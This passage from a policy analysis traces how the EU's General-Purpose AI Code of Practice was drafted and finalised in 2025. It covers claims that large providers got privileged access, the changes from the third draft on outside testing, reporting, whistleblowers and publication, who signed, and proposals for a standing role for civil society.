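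The brief's verdict is more favourable than the campaigners', but it is not fully independent evidence. It relies on the April investigation for its account of the companies' privileged access. It does not name the experts, and it thanks people from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their contributions. Still, its account of the timing fits the known sequence of events. The Commission counts three rounds of consultation, one for each published draft, and held none on the text that the chairs wrote after March.

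Some contact with companies in this period took place outside the workshops. STM, the academic publishers' association, wrote in an undated update from about June, *EU AI Act’s Code of Practice and summary of training content*, that the AI Office had "engaged bilaterally with model providers to secure support". STM complained that the Office, meanwhile, had not disclosed the copyright measures.

On 25 June more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. They warned that large providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing", as CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* quotes the letter. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline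 nears for AI Code of Practice* sets out their three demands:

- Outside testers should have to examine every model that may pose systemic risk.
- The Code should have a way to keep up with new risks, including emergency amendments for imminent large-scale threats.
- The AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people, and the office as a whole to 200. Eunews had put its staff at about 140 in April.

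None of these demands concerned access to the drafting. The signatories defended the Code as a proportionate minimum that would place most of its obligations on five to fifteen companies. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, also signed, and ALLAI's statement, *Open Letter*, describes the purpose as resisting a last-minute attack by lobbyists. But the closed drafting limited how useful the signatories' criticism of the text could be. They were responding to the March draft, which was three months old, and the Commission presented the finished version about a week later.

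The strongest accusation came on 30 June, when Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until he retired that year, and Amin Oueslati worked for The Future Society.

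They also explained that the Commission might do this because some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, so a company could win concessions by threatening not to sign. An anonymous civil society representative had similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that the companies would not get everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that the Commission could instead formally approve the Code without any signatures, perhaps in a stricter version, and make it the official measure of compliance.

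The Commission had an incentive to share drafts with companies, since Meta had announced in February, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. But that does not show that the Commission shared them. Nemitz and Oueslati named no company, meeting or document. Nemitz may have heard the claim from former colleagues, though the article does not say so.

STM's update supports the claim about bilateral meetings, but gives less support to the claim that companies saw the text early. STM thought the undisclosed copyright measures might still affect whether companies signed, which suggests that the companies had not seen those measures either. They may have seen other chapters, or seen the copyright measures later. After the Code came out, a group of MEPs including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss asked the Commission why Parliament had no say on the final changes when "most providers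 reportedly received the full text", as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The word "reportedly" indicates that the MEPs had no proof. They were also referring to most providers, whereas Nemitz and Oueslati were referring to a few American ones. Early access for some companies is plausible, but nobody has documented it.

Participants finally got an overview of the finished text at the closing Plenary on 3 July. On the same day, 46 chief executives of European companies asked the EU to delay its AI rules by two years. Laura Caroli and Risto Uuk (2025) replied in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* on 10 July, a few hours before the Commission published the Code. They argued that companies had no grounds for delay, partly because the chairs and the AI Office had spent two months trying to accommodate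 them. Caroli had predicted in November that the provider workshops would matter most, and Uuk spoke for the Future of Life Institute.

Caroli and Uuk called the provider workshops "understandable", since the companies would have to carry out the rules, but added that "civil society did not benefit from this treatment". Their complaint is more modest than Oueslati's and easier to support, because it does not depend on who saw which draft. The AI Office could have met it by holding a civil society workshop in each round, without taking anything from the companies.

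## The final Code, the split verdict and the demand for a standing role (July 2025 to December 2026)

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. It was weaker than the third draft on whistleblowers, publication and how soon officials see a company's risk report, but somewhat stronger on the range of risks a provider has to consider. SaferAI was pleased with it, while The Future Society and Pour Demain thought it left companies too much freedom. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the signatories, which now have a standing taskforce with the AI Office. Other groups' proposals for their own continuing role are much less developed.

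### What changed after the third draft

The table compares the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* with the final chapter on systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

| | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks beyond the four mandatory ones | Listed "for potential consideration" | Providers "will draw upon" them when identifying risks |
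| External evaluation before release | Outsiders assess the risks, unless the whole model is exempt | Outsiders test the model, with exemptions decided risk by risk |
| Report to the AI Office | By the time of release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Publication, where necessary | Safety frameworks, and risk reports or summaries of them | Summaries of both |
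| Whistleblowers | A commitment not to retaliate | Non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture |

The four mandatory risks are the same as in March. A provider must also list other risks that could be systemic, analyse their nature and causes, and decide which its model poses. It must draw on examples including discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. The chairs added public mental health and the concentration of power. A provider must also take account of relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel of independent experts.

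The provider of the model that marks down job applicants from certain ethnic groups must now consider the risk of discrimination, which was previously optional, and describe to the AI Office how it reached its decision. But it can still drop discrimination from the list on the same ground as before, because the final text keeps the condition that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

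Companies must therefore consider the second tier of risks but may then drop them. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, a statement from a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, welcomed a "wider variety of systemic risks" in the final text. The starting list is wider, but each company largely decides how many of those risks it tests for.

The chairs also made the entry on manipulation cover politics again. The final definition includes attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and mentions harm to democratic processes.

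### Outside testing and its exceptions

External evaluation is still the rule for every risk a provider identifies, but the chairs narrowed the external evaluators' role. Under the third draft, they would have carried out risk assessments, "including model evaluations". In the final Code they carry out only the evaluations, so they test what the model can do while the company estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be.

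Under one of two exceptions, a provider does not need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one on that risk. A provider whose model surpasses its predecessors only at hacking can therefore limit outside testing to cyber offence, much as under the second draft.

The exception is narrower than its name suggests, because the new model must score no higher than the older one on benchmarks of general capability as well as on those for the particular risk. The provider may disregard an improvement only if it is minor and does not materially increase the risk. A new flagship model would rarely qualify, since companies usually release flagships because they are more capable. Cheaper or smaller versions of an existing model would qualify more easily.

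As in the third draft, the older model need not have gone through the Code's risk process, which is the weak point. The chairs moved the cut-off for such models from 2 May to 10 July 2025. The provider must know enough about the older model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The other exception applies when a provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, up from two weeks in the third draft. It must then explain the failure to the AI Office and, as in the third draft, allow for the extra uncertainty. The chairs dropped the grace period that would have delayed the whole duty until November 2025.

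The final Code included much of the deeper access for evaluators that Pour Demain had asked for. Where appropriate, evaluators should be able to examine a model's activations and gradients (measurements of its inner workings), its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get information about training data. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But these provisions repeatedly use the words "adequate" and "as appropriate", so a company could argue for giving less.

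The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe had objected in March that outsiders would test only for risks the provider had already identified. The chairs partly addressed this by requiring evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but each evaluation still starts from a risk on the provider's list.

### When officials see the risk report

Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, a newsletter article published the same week as the final Code, cites Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain as saying that companies need not publish model reports until after deployment. Pour Demain warned that this could let risky models onto the European market "without necessary checks and balances".

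The Code has separate rules for the full report, which goes to the AI Office, and for the summary that a company may have to publish. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) picks out the full report as the most notable of the chapter's further duties. The sequence for a new model is as follows:

- The provider approves its safety framework at least two weeks before release and gives the AI Office access within five business days.
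- It completes a full risk assessment, including any outside evaluations, and may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.
- It gives the AI Office the full report by the time of release.
- If the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, it can instead send an interim report without delay and the full one up to 15 business days later.

In the interim report, the company has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to go ahead, and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape. It can leave out the test results, the description of the safeguards and the outside evaluators' reports. Officials might therefore wait three weeks after release to see the evidence behind its decision.

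So Pour Demain was right that the public can use a model before officials have examined it. A provider meets the deadline even if it delivers the full report on the day of release, before anyone at the AI Office has had a chance to read it. Companies still have to do the assessment and the outside testing before release, but officials don't have to check that work first. The third draft had the same weakness, though without the extra three weeks. The Ada Lovelace Institute had welcomed that draft's arrangements for sharing information before deployment and wanted the chairs to strengthen them.

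The chairs made the rules on later reporting stricter. They restored a fixed six-month cycle, which they had dropped in March, for reports on a provider's most capable models. A provider can skip an update if the model has not changed, if it still counts as similarly safe, or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. Providers must also keep records of serious incidents for five years, up from three.

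### Whistleblowers and the public

The third draft contained a separate commitment on whistleblowers. It would have committed companies not to retaliate against workers who told the authorities about systemic risks, and to remind staff every year of an AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one existed. The Ada Lovelace Institute already thought this version seemed "stripped back".

The final Code drops the commitment not to retaliate. Companies instead promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and not retaliating is one of seven possible signs of it, along with staff surveys and leaders who set a good example. The Code describes retaliation in more detail than before, including dismissal, demotion and lawsuits, but a company could point to other signs instead.

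After the change, workers still have some protection under EU whistleblower law. The chairs had written the March commitment partly because participants were concerned that the law did not cover companies with fewer than 50 employees. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs referred to the "limitations of current legal protections" and asked the Commission's AI Office to set up a dedicated channel that accepts anonymous reports.

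The protest over public disclosure was more organised. On 7 July, four days after the closing Plenary, a group of civil society organisations and academics called for stronger public transparency, especially about companies' risk-management documents. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) summarises their argument that such transparency is fully consistent with the AI Act's provisions and principles. In March, the chairs had made publication conditional, citing closer alignment with the Act.

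The main loss since March concerned the safety frameworks. Under the third draft, a company that had to publish would have released its full framework with redactions, but the final Code requires only a summary. The third draft had already allowed summaries for reports on individual models. Farrell called the final provisions "underwhelming". Both versions require publication only where it is necessary to assess or mitigate risk, which the company judges first. This condition probably matters more than the length of the document.

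A group of MEPs, including Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara and Axel Voss, also protested. Transformer quotes them criticising "the last-minute removal of key areas" and weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. The first criticism fits the removal of the whistleblower commitment and the published frameworks, which were both in the last draft that participants could comment on. The second is only partly fair, because the final Code has a stricter process for identifying risks.

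Benifei's position was more mixed. He told Andrews that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had won "important concessions", so they had no excuse for not upholding the Code. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that the group's co-chairs urged everyone involved to resist further weakening of the Code.

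### The safety organisations' verdicts

Siméon Campos of SaferAI gave the warmest assessment, calling the Code a major success. The final text has companies follow the risk-management process that SaferAI had promoted. Campos judged the Code mainly on whether it included that process, and by that standard the cuts to the publication and whistleblowing provisions are secondary.

The Future Society said in a statement quoted by Transformer that providers had gained "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management", noting that companies identify the systemic risks and set the thresholds for what is unacceptable.

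This accurately describes who decides first. The provider chooses which risks to assess beyond the four mandatory ones, and it sets the limit for every risk. But "unilateral" goes too far, because the provider has to justify its limits to the AI Office and describe the conditions under which its reasoning would fail. Earlier drafts would also have let providers define their own limits, so this discretion was not a late concession. The alternative was for officials or the chairs to set common limits. That would have made providers easier to compare, but it would have required agreement on how to measure risks such as loss of control, for which the methods are still changing.

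Campos and The Future Society therefore disagree more about how far to trust companies and the AI Office, which supervises them, than about the text. The process SaferAI likes can work as intended if the AI Office rejects weak justifications, but The Future Society's description will be close to the truth if the office accepts whatever it receives.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) is more neutral. It calls the Code a "clear framework" for meeting the Act's requirements and explains each measure without grading it.

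Outside these four organisations, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), predicted that the Code would make leading companies' practices safer. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS, a human rights organisation that had criticised the third draft, found the final version more balanced but thought the Commission had put private interests ahead of requests to strengthen fundamental rights.

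Industry was not satisfied either. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, said in its statement *AI Act* (2025) that the Code still placed a "disproportionate burden" on providers.

### Who signed

Mistral said on the day of publication that it would sign, and called the rules "manageable", according to Transformer. This weakened the argument that only large American companies could afford to comply. The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, also includes Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* reports that those who declined worried the Code would stifle innovation.

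Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which the safety organisations cared about most. xAI was a useful company for the chapter to cover. Transformer noted that xAI had launched Grok 4 in the week the Code came out, apparently without releasing any safety information. A signatory has to give the AI Office a full risk report for a new model of that kind, but it has to publish a summary only if the necessity condition is met.

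The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records. This approval did not depend on signatures, as Nemitz and Oueslati had pointed out in June.

### A role after the drafting

The signatories have formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure that companies apply the Code consistently. Its rules of procedure and list of members are written down, which makes it more formal than the provider workshops held during the drafting.

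The taskforce also continues the practice of meeting providers separately. It gives companies a regular forum to discuss with their supervisor what the Code's many flexible terms mean, such as "adequate" access or a "minor" increase in capability. The AI Office's earlier reason for separate meetings still applies, but how these terms are interpreted could decide how much outside testing takes place, and evaluators and safety researchers also have relevant knowledge.

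Benifei called for "ongoing dialogue with civil society" during enforcement, alongside robust oversight and real consequences for companies that break the rules, but did not specify a procedure. Confidentiality is a good reason to keep outsiders away from individual cases, since the reports contain commercial secrets and details that could help an attacker, and the Act obliges officials to protect this information. The concern applies much less to general questions of interpretation, which the AI Office could discuss with civil society in parallel meetings or open sessions of the taskforce.

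Article 67 of the AI Act creates an advisory forum with a balanced membership from industry, smaller companies, civil society and academia, which advises the Commission and the AI Board. A seat there would give a safety organisation a formal position that it never had in the drafting. But the forum covers the whole Act, not only general-purpose models, and its advice is not binding.

The chairs made the most detailed proposal for the Code's future. They asked the Commission to review and update the safety chapter regularly, for instance every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. They also wanted a way to make emergency changes, in very rare cases, that would take effect immediately.

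The plan offers civil society less than it first appears to. The chairs wanted input from "relevant stakeholders including independent experts", but they thought a review need not be as thorough as the original nine-month process, and they did not say who should see drafts or when. An emergency change would leave little or no time for consultation. The third draft had also noted that companies would need to sign any update. Companies could therefore again threaten to refuse, and a review might weaken the Code as easily as strengthen it.

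WITNESS nevertheless hopes that updates to the Code will strengthen rights and accountability, and Partnership on AI wants future versions to give more guidance on what companies should publish.

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, was more concerned with procedure. It said that the final round had concentrated on the companies that provide models, and that this lack of diversity may have weakened the standard. Another full consultation after March would have answered the criticism, but the Code was already late and the duties began on 2 August 2025. A quicker remedy would be a rule that any draft shown to a provider goes to every participant at the same time. The rule would cover only the chairs' text, so companies could still explain their technical problems in private. It would also make accusations of exclusive access like Nemitz and Oueslati's much easier to settle.

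Such a rule would need to be in writing, because participants had no way to enforce the promises of July 2024. A written procedure could set a deadline for minutes and a minimum period for comments. It would also be useful for other codes, since the Act provides for codes on labelling AI-generated content. But fixed rules slow down a process whose main advantage over formal standards is speed, and a company that dislikes a code could use any breach of the rules to challenge it.

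Outside organisations already have one practical role under the Code, as evaluators. They need expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and good information security, and they must be financially independent of the company whose model they evaluate. These conditions favour technical safety organisations over most rights groups. The independence requirement matters because some non-profits in the field advise developers.

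How much any of this achieves depends on the AI Office's capacity. The chairs praised its staff but said it had too few, and that constant urgent deadlines meant nobody had the job of following the latest developments in AI. They supported the call for 100 people in the safety unit and asked for a separate foresight team. They also urged the Commission to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, with higher pay, faster hiring and trips to California to approach candidates.

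Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over providers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order a recall. Before that date, the AI Office could receive a signatory's risk report and ask questions about it, but could not compel the company to answer.
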